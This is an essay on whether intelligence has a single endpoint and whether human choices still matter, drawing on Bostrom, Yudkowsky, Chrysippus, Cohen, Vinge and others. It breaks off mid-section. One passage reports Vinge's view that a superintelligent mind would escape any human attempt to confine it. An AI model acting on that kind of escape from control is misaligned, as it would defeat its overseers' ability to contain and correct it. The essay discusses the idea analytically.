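# If Intelligence Has a Single Endpoint, Do Human Choices Still Matter?

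## What does it mean to say that intelligence has a single endpoint?

The belief that history has a destination is old. The major religions all teach something about the final fate of humanity, and Kant, Hegel and Marx each included a version of the idea in their philosophy. In a more recent version, technology or intelligence itself drives history toward its destination. On this view, minds that grow capable enough will reach a single lasting final state, or endpoint, wherever they started and whatever people chose to do along the way. Believers have had several kinds of endpoint in mind. Whether there is one, and what it would mean for the value of acting now, depends a good deal on which kind they mean.

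Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who both later became well known for writing about the dangers of AI, argued about this in November 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with high hopes of future technology. They were discussing the Singularity, the supposed moment when minds far more intelligent than humans come into being and humans lose control of events. On 19 November, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that ideal efficiency would require only one such entity "among all the races of all the Universes". Two days later he added that goals converge at high enough levels of intelligence, and that every Singularity might behave in exactly the same way as seen from outside, such as by expanding in all directions at the speed of light or diving into a black hole. Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. In Bostrom's summary, Yudkowsky thought that the world after the Singularity could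 take care of itself. Bostrom thought that, for all anyone knew, several outcomes might be possible and which one occurred "might depend on human choices" made beforehand, so he wanted to know what the possibilities were.

The argument continued into December. On 2 December, Yudkowsky told another member of the list that what matters is that the intelligence should exist: "After that, I've handed over the responsibility." Bostrom suggested that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by one year if the delay would dramatically raise the chance that everyone now alive survived it. Yudkowsky replied that if waiting really was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind the superintelligences, and people could leave the moral obligations to them. He added that delay gave humanity more time to wipe itself out. On 6 December, he compared the Singularity to a "titanic, three-billion-ton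 truck" that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom replied that people should latch on to the truck early, since that gets harder as it picks up speed, and try to get into the driver's seat.

Yudkowsky was less resigned than the truck makes him sound. He thought humanity might well destroy itself before any Singularity came, and he was in a hurry for that reason. He denied only that people could influence what came afterwards. He also wasn't certain that it would end well. If the new minds turned out not to be bound by morality, he admitted, there would be "a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out without trying. Both men expected something enormous and took seriously the idea that it might end in one dominant power, but they disagreed about whether anyone could steer it. They could disagree because "a single endpoint" can refer to what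 intelligent beings are able to do, to who is in charge, or to what those beings want.

### An endpoint of capability

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the most careful statement about what intelligent beings will be able to do, called the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, if efforts to develop science and technology do not effectively cease, humanity or its successors will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture concerns abilities, such as control over the biology of ageing, and does not specify which drug or device will provide them.

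Bostrom takes the claim seriously because neglecting a line of research seldom closes it for good. Suppose that governments fund one field and neglect another. The neglected field may still develop by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make it so easy to advance that a tiny effort is enough. Funding then affects when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. Bostrom does not think the claim is true by definition, and he names two ways it could fail. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though other research continued. He also allows that a reader might accept only that *most* important capabilities will be developed. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* words the claim more loosely,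 extending it to every capability that the laws of physics allow. This version is much bolder, because one trivial ability that nobody ever bothered to acquire would refute it.

The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it doesn't cover a world in which humanity dies out or gives research up. Bostrom thinks that giving it up for good would be hard. Enough people would have to become unwilling to go on, and the ban would have to reach every country and every underground movement and hold for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcing it, such as global surveillance, might themselves transform the human condition. It is still possible, however, and he also describes a very stable political system, maintained by surveillance and control of the population, that chooses to keep things as they are.

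Even if research never stops and the conjecture is true, much remains open. Bostrom lists the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs under which people deploy them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. Having a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

### An endpoint of political order

To discuss who is in charge, Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In September 1998 he described a singleton to the Extropians as a power without external competition, limited only by physical nature and by standards it sets itself. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it more fully as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Among other powers, this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert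 effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach.

The definition of a singleton is deliberately broad. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom also describes two less obvious routes. All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values, and he is willing to count those values and everyone who holds them as one agency. Or a moral code might spread that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had joined and could check on one another, holdouts would have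 a self-interested reason to join.

A singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Examples include arms races and a race to colonise space, which in a model by the economist Robin Hanson uses up the resources the colonists are racing for.

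The singleton hypothesis is the further claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He points to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies, and to technologies that would make central control easier, such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI. A group that gained a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, or suddenly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations were both responses to world wars.

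These reasons support a better-than-even bet that a singleton will form, but Bostrom also gives reasons against it. Wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder, and if a singleton's disadvantages outweighed its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might keep one from forming. Even if one did form, it might not be an endpoint. Bostrom's 1998 "singleton thesis" was that a *permanent* singleton would form in the fairly near future. His 2005 hypothesis is only that one will form, and he adds separately that it *might* be perpetually stable, if security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. Someone who claims that a singleton would be the last stage of political history has to argue for that stability too.

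The hypothesis could be true whether the future is splendid or appalling, because a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could prevent ruinous wars, or stop a small elite from using a technological lead against everyone else. When a state ruins its economy today, rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and a flourishing neighbour may inspire reform. A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state because it would have no rivals or neighbours to make these remedies possible.

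### Why one endpoint does not bring the others with it

In the third kind of endpoint, which concerns values, all sufficiently advanced minds end up wanting the same things. Yudkowsky meant this when he wrote that goals converge. It is easy to infer one of the three claims from another, but nearly all of these inferences are mistaken.

Complete technology does not require a single ruler. Several great powers could each have every important capability and keep competing, which is roughly what happens in Hanson's space race. It also does not require agreement about goals, since the conjecture does not cover what anyone does with the capabilities.

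A singleton could form early and then forbid further research. Bostrom, in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, points out that when one country has adopted policies that stopped its growth, others have kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor to do this. Technology would then never be completed, but this would not refute the completion conjecture, because the conjecture's condition would not have been met. A singleton does not need shared goals either. Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998 that it could choose to embody a "tooth-and-claw ecology" internally. He also said that the hypothesis does not specify which goal a singleton would pursue, and that one possible goal was to let humans and their successors follow their own aims without coercion.

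Shared goals do not guarantee complete technology, since minds that agreed about everything might agree to stop inventing. The step from shared goals to a singleton is the hardest to reject, because Bostrom himself counts a convergence of values as a way for a singleton to form. But shared goals do not always produce one. Two dictators who each want to rule the world have, in one sense, the same goal, and it puts them in conflict. For shared goals to produce a singleton, the minds must want the same *state of the world*, not just the same thing for themselves. They must also be able to fend off everyone who disagrees, including minds not advanced enough to have converged. And they must be within reach of one another, since Bostrom allows for many singletons in a universe large enough to keep them out of contact.

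### Teleology, determinism, inevitability and fatalism

People who argue about endpoints use four words that sound alike and mean different things.

Teleology explains a process by the end toward which it is directed. A puppy grows into a dog, and many biologists and philosophers have felt that an account of its growth would be incomplete without the adult dog. Wendt (2003), a scholar of international relations, uses the puppy in *Why a World State is Inevitable* to show that a process can have a direction without anyone intending it. The puppy does not seek to become a dog, whereas people who build a house have the end in mind. Wendt thinks that the system of states resembles the puppy in this respect and will mature into a world state.

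Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes later, including human choices. In a pinball machine, for example, how far you pull the plunger and the exact position of every pin determine where the ball goes. But if you had pulled the plunger slightly further, the ball might have gone down the other side, so determinism doesn't mean that the ball would have ended up in the same place whatever you did.

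An outcome is inevitable, relative to a set of choices, if it comes about whichever of them is made. Ice cream left on a kitchen table in July will melt whether it is in the blue bowl or the white one. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a thesis on how historians explain science, argues that inevitability and determinism are almost completely independent. The paths that history might have taken can be pictured as lines running from left to right. Determinism means that no line forks, while inevitability means that the lines draw together, so that different beginnings lead to much the same end. Lines that never fork may still spread apart, as in pinball, and lines that fork may meet again, as when a leaf in a river goes left or right of each rock by pure chance and still reaches the sea. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats contingency and necessity as matters of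 degree. An outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. This has the advantage of allowing for tendencies in history without appealing to teleology.

Fatalism, as most people use the word, is the view that what will happen will happen regardless of what anyone does, so deliberating is pointless. A driver who leaves the seat belt off because "when your time is up, it's up" is a fatalist about car crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes fatalism from determinism by what guarantees the outcome. Fatalists attribute it to the will of the gods or some purpose built into the universe, while determinists attribute it to ordinary causes, including whether the driver wears a seat belt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers often use the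 word more narrowly, for the view that nobody ever has the power to act otherwise than they do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, finds fatalism "barely coherent" when taken as the general claim that human choice has no influence on the future, and suggests it may be no more than an expression of resignation.

An endpoint can also be predictable without being inevitable. Bostrom remarks that it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour into her journey but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours. The far future might likewise be easier to predict than the near future. But her arrival is predictable partly because she intends to arrive, and she could still change her mind and turn back.

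### Fixed for whom, and at what level of detail

Whether an endpoint is fixed depends on which choices are available. The ice cream will melt whichever bowl you choose, but melting is no longer inevitable if you can also put it in the freezer. Likewise, under the completion conjecture, the final stock of capabilities may well be fixed if the only choices are about which research to fund first, but not if ending research altogether is also an option. The truck of 1998 also looks unstoppable only if humanity destroying itself first doesn't count as a way of stopping it.

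The level of description matters just as much. Bouterse uses the example of the shooting of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Knowing only that there was an attempt on his life, we can say that he might have lived. If war would have broken out even then, the First World War was inevitable in a stronger sense than determinism provides. Otherwise, it depended on the assassination succeeding. But "war" here could mean any war between the great powers that decade, or the specific war that began that summer, with the same alliances and the same deaths. The vaguer the description, the easier it is to call the outcome inevitable. For Bouterse, such disputes depend largely on what each side counts as historically possible and as significantly different.

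"There will be some world order" is true on almost any view of the future, so it tells us almost nothing. "There will be a singleton" is a real prediction, and "there will be a democratic singleton" is a much stronger one, but nothing in the singleton hypothesis favours a democracy over a dictatorship. Wendt's theory also leaves the form of the endpoint largely open. He argues that a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, is inevitable, and guesses that it will take one or two centuries. But he thinks many pathways lead there and human agency matters along all of them. The finished state could keep national armies, leave culture and the economy to local politics, and have no single leader. His critics think even this claims too much. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little besides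 death is beyond the power of human free will and social construction.

Bostrom's shorter essay describes a civilisation spreading through space much as Yudkowsky had eleven years earlier. Seen from outside, the civilisation might take a simple and predictable form, a sphere of technology centred on the Earth and growing in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Yudkowsky had suggested that every Singularity might look like this, and Bostrom does not dispute that coarse description. But he thinks that what happens inside the sphere, including what kinds of lives it holds and whether it holds any experience at all, would depend on initial conditions and on how things developed from there. He thinks some of those initial conditions could be choices that people make in this century.

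## If the endpoint is fixed, does it follow that choices do not matter?

In 1998 Yudkowsky was ready to hand over responsibility as soon as a superintelligence existed, because he thought nobody could influence what came afterwards. The step from a settled future to the pointlessness of trying is much older. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument. Its best-known version is in Cicero's *De Fato*, or *On Fate*, which he wrote in the unsettled months after the murder of Julius Caesar in 44 BC. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

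1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero thought the name fitted, since anyone who accepted the argument would do nothing for the rest of their life. The argument also applies outside medicine. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) gives a general version, whose first premise is that if some event will occur, it will occur whether or not you take a given action. The event could also be a world state or the arrival of superintelligence.

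Cicero's second version of the argument does not use the word "fated": if it has been true from all eternity that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor. To escape this conclusion, some philosophers gave up the principle that every statement is either true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Aristotle, on the usual reading, denied that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today, and Epicurus did the same. The sceptic Carneades thought this unnecessary, because the truth of a prediction depends on what happens and does not cause it. If a patient sees a doctor and gets better, the treatment causes her recovery, even though "She will recover" was already true a thousand years earlier.

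### Chrysippus and the co-fated doctor

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, could not answer the argument by denying fate, because the Stoics believed that God had arranged an unbroken chain of causes that brings about every event. He accepted that your recovery may be fated and disputed the first premise instead.

He distinguished simple outcomes, which happen whatever you do, from joined ones, which are fated together with the things that bring them about, or "co-fated". Even if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he still has to sleep with his wife, and even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

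Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a particular day, whatever he does. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this "quite inapt", because the time of Socrates' death depends on what he does, and suggests that Cicero may have mixed up his examples. A better example would have been that Socrates will die at some time, since here too the outcome is easier to call inevitable when it is described more vaguely.

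### Does the reply work?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism says that Chrysippus's reply "seems exactly right". Being fated to recover doesn't make seeing the doctor pointless, because you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. *The Oxford Companion to Philosophy*, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), similarly argues on behalf of determinists that it may be determined that only calling the doctor will cure us.

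The fault in the version without fate is harder to identify, and the encyclopedia leaves it open. One plausible diagnosis is that "whether or not" has a weak and a strong reading. Suppose a patient calls a doctor and recovers because of it. On the weak reading, the first premise only rules out two cases, that she calls and does not recover and that she does not call and does not recover. This is true of anyone who recovers. On the strong reading, she would have recovered even if she had not called. Only the strong reading would make her call pointless, and it is false if the doctor saved her life. The argument sounds convincing because we accept the premise on the weak reading and draw the conclusion from the strong one. Ordinary sentences with "if" do not always fit either reading neatly, though, which helps explain why the exact fault is still disputed.

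"Fated" is also ambiguous. Meyer, in *Fatalism as a Metaphysical Thesis*, defines an agent as fated to do something if they did it and nothing they could have done would have prevented it. If we extend this definition to recoveries, the first premise is true, since a recovery that nothing could prevent will happen without a doctor. But then there is no reason to accept the third premise, because many patients are neither fated to recover nor fated not to, and their recovery depends on treatment. A defender of the idle argument needs a sense of "fated" that makes both premises true.

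Determinism might seem to supply one. If earlier causes fixed everything, perhaps the only thing you could have done is what you did, and then nothing you could have done would have changed the result. Carneades pressed an objection of this kind. If every event follows from a connected chain of earlier causes, he argued, necessity governs everything and nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, so not everything that happens is fated. (As a sceptic, Carneades made up arguments to induce doubt, and O'Keefe thinks that he probably did not endorse this one.)

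The Stoics accepted that you may lack the power to choose otherwise, but denied that this makes your choice useless. Even if it was determined that you would seek treatment for an illness, you would still have died without it. They could say the same about thinking. Suppose you weigh up a job offer for a week and accept it. If your acceptance was determined, so was the week of thought that led to it, and you might have done something stupid without that thought. The Stoic Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder, which needs a push to start moving but rolls because of its own shape. Likewise, events outside you prompt a choice, but how you respond depends on what you are like.

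This answer doesn't settle whether people in a determined world are free or deserve blame, and not everyone accepts what it says about deliberation. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that many of the objections which Alexander, a later follower of Aristotle, raised against the Stoics rest on misunderstandings, but argues that his version of the lazy argument does work against them. Even so, a choice can have effects when the person could not have chosen otherwise, and it needs only those effects to make the future better or worse. Denying that choices have effects would mean denying much else. In *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, Berkovski argues that anyone who holds that logic alone rules out any power of choice must also deny that anything causes anything, so they would have to deny that medicine has any effect, as well as the decision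 to take it.

So the fact that an endpoint will happen, or even that the laws of physics guarantee it, is not by itself a reason to stop acting. Someone who thinks action is pointless has to show that the endpoint is a simple outcome in Chrysippus's sense, meaning it would arrive even if people behaved quite differently.

### Inevitable because of what people choose

Marxists faced a political form of the idle argument. Molyneux, a socialist writer, raises the apparent inconsistency between believing that laws govern history and calling on people to join revolutionary politics. If socialism is coming anyway, workers might as well wait for it.

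An outcome can be inevitable because people will predictably choose it, even though it would not come about if they chose something else. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a founder of "analytical" Marxism, had particular reason to consider the role of choice, because in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* he defended a view on which forms of society, in words quoted by Left Voice, "rise and fall according as they enable or impede" the growth of human productive power. In a footnote quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), he wrote that insofar as the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is so "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", and not in spite of what they may do. He returned to the question in an essay, "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism".

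A story in Cohen's book, one he called "somewhat naive", helps show how this works. A poor and equal community lives beside a river and wants to be better off. One member suggests building treadmills to pump more water onto the fields. Everybody likes the idea, and the treadmills work, but nobody wants to walk on them all day, so the community chooses the treaders by lot. The work is so unpleasant that the treaders need strict supervision, and plenty of people apply to be supervisors. Gradually, the society of equals becomes one of supervisors, farmers and treaders.

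Cohen told the story to explain how a need for productive progress can bring about a change in social relations. It also shows a sort of inevitability that runs through people's choices. If any community in that position would want more food and would take these steps to get it, an observer could predict the class society before anyone built a treadmill. But if the villagers had preferred to stay poor and equal, the classes would never have formed. They would not have formed either if the villagers had heard the prediction, concluded that treadmills were coming anyway, and gone home. (One villager might still ask why she should help if all the others will, but that is a different question.)

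By the definition of inevitability in terms of choices, the class society is inevitable only relative to small changes, such as which villager first suggests the treadmills, and not relative to what the villagers as a whole choose. In *Historical Necessity*, Northcott (2026) also treats necessity as relative, and concludes that it belongs to a particular historical explanation and not to history itself. "Socialism is inevitable" is therefore incomplete until someone says which changes socialism would survive. It might survive the death of any one leader but not a loss of interest among the workers.

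How confident anyone should be about what people are "bound to do" is a separate question. Jacobin concedes that not everybody is equally rational, but adds that the same objection applies to the supply and demand curves of introductory economics, which still predict things. That argument supports only a strong tendency, which can fail. Marx and Engels also allowed for failure, at least sometimes. Gasper, in *Is Marxism deterministic?*, treats the *Communist Manifesto*'s talk of inevitability as a rhetorical flourish, because Marx and Engels write a few pages earlier that class struggle can end in "the common ruin of the contending classes".

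Arguments about technology often have Cohen's form as well. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought that progress towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and was terrified. In his view, every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got there first. So Vinge's Singularity is inevitable because people compete, rather than regardless of what they do, and his argument would not apply to a species that could reliably agree to stop competing.

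### Suppose it comes whatever anyone does

We can grant the fatalist much more than Cohen or Vinge needs by supposing that the endpoint is a simple outcome after all and that no choice open to anyone could prevent it.

Death is a fixed endpoint for everyone, but nobody concludes that it doesn't matter whether a child gets treatment for pneumonia. It matters whether she dies at six or at ninety, what she does in between, and how much pain she is in. The Stoics compared a person and fate to a dog tied to a cart, which can follow willingly or be dragged to the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Chrysippus meant that fate fixes the destination and leaves the manner of travel to us, since he held that our choices help to bring outcomes about. Read that way, though, the comparison shows why choices can matter even when the endpoint is fixed, because being dragged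 is considerably worse than walking.

Marx thought societies were in something like this position. In the preface to *Capital* he wrote that a society which has discovered the law of its own development can neither leap over the stages nor abolish them by legislation, "but it can shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". This is why he gave so much space in the book to English factory laws, from which he thought other countries could learn. On his view, a factory act could make a great difference to those who had to work in the factories, even though it could not spare a country from capitalism.

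To *shorten* the birth-pangs is to change the timing, while to *lessen* them is to change how bad the time before the birth is. The two aims can conflict, as when a government forces industry to grow faster by working people harder. Neither verb specifies who bears the pain, or who dies before reaching the destination. Two routes to the same destination might involve equal amounts of suffering, with one spreading it thinly over everybody and the other concentrating it on a single generation or country.

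Vinge drew a similar conclusion about the Singularity. He argued that nobody could prevent it, but added that "we are the initiators" and that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things". He thought people were free to set the initial conditions and to make things happen in ways less hostile to them. The avalanche comparison fits because ski patrols set off avalanches on purpose while the slopes are empty. The snow ends up at the bottom of the mountain either way, but the timing protects skiers.

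Vinge was not optimistic about how well people would use this freedom. Once the new minds existed, he thought, nobody could keep them locked up, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its jailers would find a way out. Strict rules would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the rivals. People would therefore have to act beforehand, and he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He suggested putting more effort into amplifying human intelligence with computers and networks, alongside AI. He had hoped that this would prove clearly safer, but he concluded only that it might provide more options. Amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from millions of years of deadly competition. On Vinge's account, then, people can affect the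 outcome but may not know how to improve it.

The initial conditions matter so much to Vinge because "the Singularity" could mean very different outcomes for humanity. Humans could go physically extinct, or minds like ours could be kept as components in larger machines, some only to process signals. At best, he thought, humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered well. Even if a Singularity would come whatever anyone did, whether it was a good one might still depend on what people chose to do.

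Cohen came to think that Marxists had made this sort of mistake. In a lecture called *Hegel in Marx*, he examined the "obstetric motif", his name for the idea that a new society grows in the womb of the old one and needs only a midwife. According to Jacobin, he objected that the metaphor had led many Marxists to neglect the hard work of deciding what a socialist society should look like. Unlike a midwife, who only delivers the baby, a revolutionary who takes over a country has to decide how to run it, and "socialism" leaves most of those decisions open. Cohen spent much of his later career on justice and equality, and the London Review of Books' *Why Not Socialism?*, a review of his last book, notes that he came to describe himself as an "ex-Marxist".

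### The value of the route

Now suppose the endpoint is fixed in every respect that matters, including this last one, so that it is equally good however people reach it. Simple arithmetic shows what their choices can still affect.

Suppose the endpoint is worth 10 units of value a year for as long as it lasts. Route A is slow and fairly pleasant. It reaches the endpoint after 100 years, and each year until then is worth 2. Route B is fast and horrible. It reaches the endpoint after 60 years, but each year until then is worth −5, which is worse than if there were nothing of value at all.

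Now add up the value of each route over the first *T* years, where *T* is at least 100:

- Route A: (100 × 2) + 10 × (*T* − 100) = 10*T* − 800
- Route B: (60 × −5) + 10 × (*T* − 60) = 10*T* − 900

Route A is better by 100, whatever *T* is. Compared with having the endpoint from the start, route A falls short by 8 a year for 100 years, or 800 in total, and route B falls short by 15 a year for 60 years, or 900 in total.

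Route A's lead changes until both routes have reached the endpoint. When route B arrives in year 60, A has a total of 120 and B has −300, so A leads by 420. For the next 40 years, B is at the endpoint while A is still on its way, and B catches up by 8 a year, or 320 altogether. When A arrives in year 100, it is still 100 ahead. From then on both gain 10 every year, so the gap stays at 100.

| Years counted | Total on route A | Total on route B | A's lead | Lead as a share of A's total |
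|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 9,200 | 9,100 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 99,200 | 99,100 | 100 | 0.1% |

The share shrinks because the lead stays the same while the total keeps growing. The choice of route still matters just as much, because a choice should depend on what differs between the options, and here that is 100 units however far ahead we look. Sixty years of misery are no less bad if a very long and happy period follows them. Nearly all of the 99,200 comes from the endpoint, which people get on either route, so it gives them no reason to prefer one.

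Arriving early has value in this example, so it does not show that slower is better. If life on route B were worth −3 a year instead of −5, B's total would exceed A's by 20. On route A, each year of delay lowers the total by 8, because it replaces a year worth 10 with a year worth 2. When Bostrom suggested postponing the Singularity by a year to save the people then alive, he was proposing to accept a loss like this for a benefit he thought was larger. Yudkowsky's hurry also makes sense in these terms if the years before the Singularity are bad or dangerous enough.

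The totals also leave out a conflict between generations. Suppose the figures describe how well each person's life goes in a given year. Someone who lives from year 0 to year 60 gets 120 on route A and −300 on route B, and doesn't experience the endpoint on either. Someone who lives from year 50 to year 90 gets 80 on route A. On route B she has ten bad years and then thirty years at the endpoint, for a total of 250. She would have good reason to prefer B, even though it makes life worse for people who die before the endpoint. If we add up the years, we treat her gains as making up for their losses, and many people would reject that.

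The arithmetic assumes that both routes are certain to reach the endpoint. Suppose instead that route B carries a 1 per cent chance that humanity dies out in year 60, after which there is nothing of value. Over 10,000 years, this lowers B's expected total by 994, nearly ten times A's original lead. The endpoint is then no longer guaranteed whatever people do, and the main reason to avoid route B is the risk of never reaching it.

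The shrinking share does matter when we compare changing the route with improving the endpoint. Suppose someone on route A could raise the value of the endpoint from 10 a year to 10.1. By year 1,100 this improvement would have added 100 units, as much as choosing A over B. By year 10,000 it would have added 990. Improving the endpoint can therefore easily outweigh everything that happens on the way, provided its quality is open to even slight influence and the influence lasts. If its quality is fixed, nobody can make that improvement, and the choice between A and B still makes a difference of 100 units.

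## Do history, evolution or physics push toward one end?

Routes A and B led to the same endpoint by assumption. Several writers have argued that the real world also has an endpoint, or at least a direction. They looked for evidence in the fossil record, the history of trade and government, the speed of computers and the physics of heat. They disagree about how much is left for people to decide and whether anything has to be aiming at the result.

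### Five accounts of where things are heading

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, gave the most ambitious account. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. Single cells joined to form animals, some animals developed brains, and human minds were now joining into a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth. In the 1940s, he described the world's communications as a "generalized nervous system" that would end hostility between nations. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) calls this prediction premature.

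Teilhard thought the noosphere was heading for the Omega Point, where all minds would unite in love and in God while each remained a distinct person. This is mainly an endpoint of values. He believed that Omega already exists outside time and space and draws the world toward it. *Technology and Interdependence* (2003), notes on a lecture by the American journalist Robert Wright, is printed with an extract from his book *Nonzero* in which he admits that he finds this obscure. His best guess is "a kind of giant organic brotherly-love blob". Teilhard thought people could refuse to take part. He considered two possible endings, one in which humanity converges in peace, and one in which good and evil grow side by side until the noosphere splits and only part of it reaches Omega.

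Wright thought that Teilhard had noticed a real pattern, and looked for a materialist explanation. In *The Storm Before the Calm*, the introduction to *Nonzero*, Wright (2001) finds one in game theory. In a zero-sum game such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose, like the three astronauts trying to get the damaged Apollo 13 home. New technologies, such as writing and the steamship, let people play non-zero-sum games with more partners over greater distances. Societies then develop institutions to collect the gains, and so grow larger and more complex. Wright thinks this has been happening for at least 15,000 years and is now producing social organisation on a planetary scale, which would be an endpoint of political order.

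Wright calls this humanity's "destiny", by which he means very likely rather than inevitable. A poppy seed's destiny is to become a poppy, he says, even though some seeds end up on bagels. Humanity might blow up the world. If it doesn't, people can still choose between futures with more or less freedom, privacy, order and wealth, and they can make the transition less painful. His later book *The God Test* adds AI systems to Teilhard's global brain. According to Undark's *Book Review* (2026), Wright now thinks that steering this brain toward a good future will take enormous moral and political effort, and that without that effort there is "an uncomfortably high risk of catastrophe".

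The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology has advanced at least exponentially since it began, as evolution did before it. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he attributes this acceleration to positive feedback, because evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster. He predicts an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and by 2045 a merger with machines that multiplies human intelligence a billionfold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, reports that he treats this Singularity as inevitable. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes an endpoint of capability, a last epoch in which intelligence spreads through the universe and the universe "wakes up". People build the technology and can guard against its dangers, but Kurzweil doesn't think they could give it up altogether.

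Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the system of all human inventions the "technium". In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he argued that it continues trends already present in living things, including those toward greater complexity, diversity, specialisation and sentience. He based this partly on how often several people invent the same thing at about the same time. Kelly thought broad kinds of technology were inevitable, but that their details and the rules for using them were open. He compared this to growing up, since every child who lives long enough becomes a teenager, but teenagers turn out differently. Kelly describes a direction without a final state, so strictly speaking he doesn't believe in an endpoint.

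The most recent account comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that developed on Twitter. Its argument from physics appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos. According to the *Notes*, thermodynamics favours arrangements of matter that are better at capturing useful energy and turning it into entropy, a measure of disorder. Life is good at this, intelligence makes life better at it, and capitalism is a further form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. On this view, the process is heading for a "technocapital singularity", people should speed it up, and the resulting minds need not be human or biological.

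| Account | Claimed end | Claimed driver | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard | Union of all minds at the Omega Point (values) | Rising complexity and consciousness, drawn by Omega | Join in or refuse |
| Wright | Stable social organisation of the whole planet (political order) | Gains from cooperation | Avoid disaster, ease the transition, choose among versions |
| Kurzweil | Merger with machines, then a universe full of intelligence (capability) | Each advance speeds up the next | Build it and reduce the dangers |
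| Kelly | A direction with no final state | Trends that technology shares with life | Choose the details and the rules |
| e/acc | The "technocapital singularity" (capability) | A thermodynamic bias, then competition | Speed it up or slow it down |

### Aiming at a goal or settling in a valley

A marble dropped into a mixing bowl rolls about for a while and stops at the bottom. It does this from almost any starting point on the side of the bowl, but it isn't trying to get anywhere. Slope and friction explain everything it does, and if you put a spoon in its way, it rests against the spoon. A hungry dog on its way to a food bowl, by contrast, may go round through the garden if you shut the kitchen door, and it's hard to explain that detour without mentioning the food.

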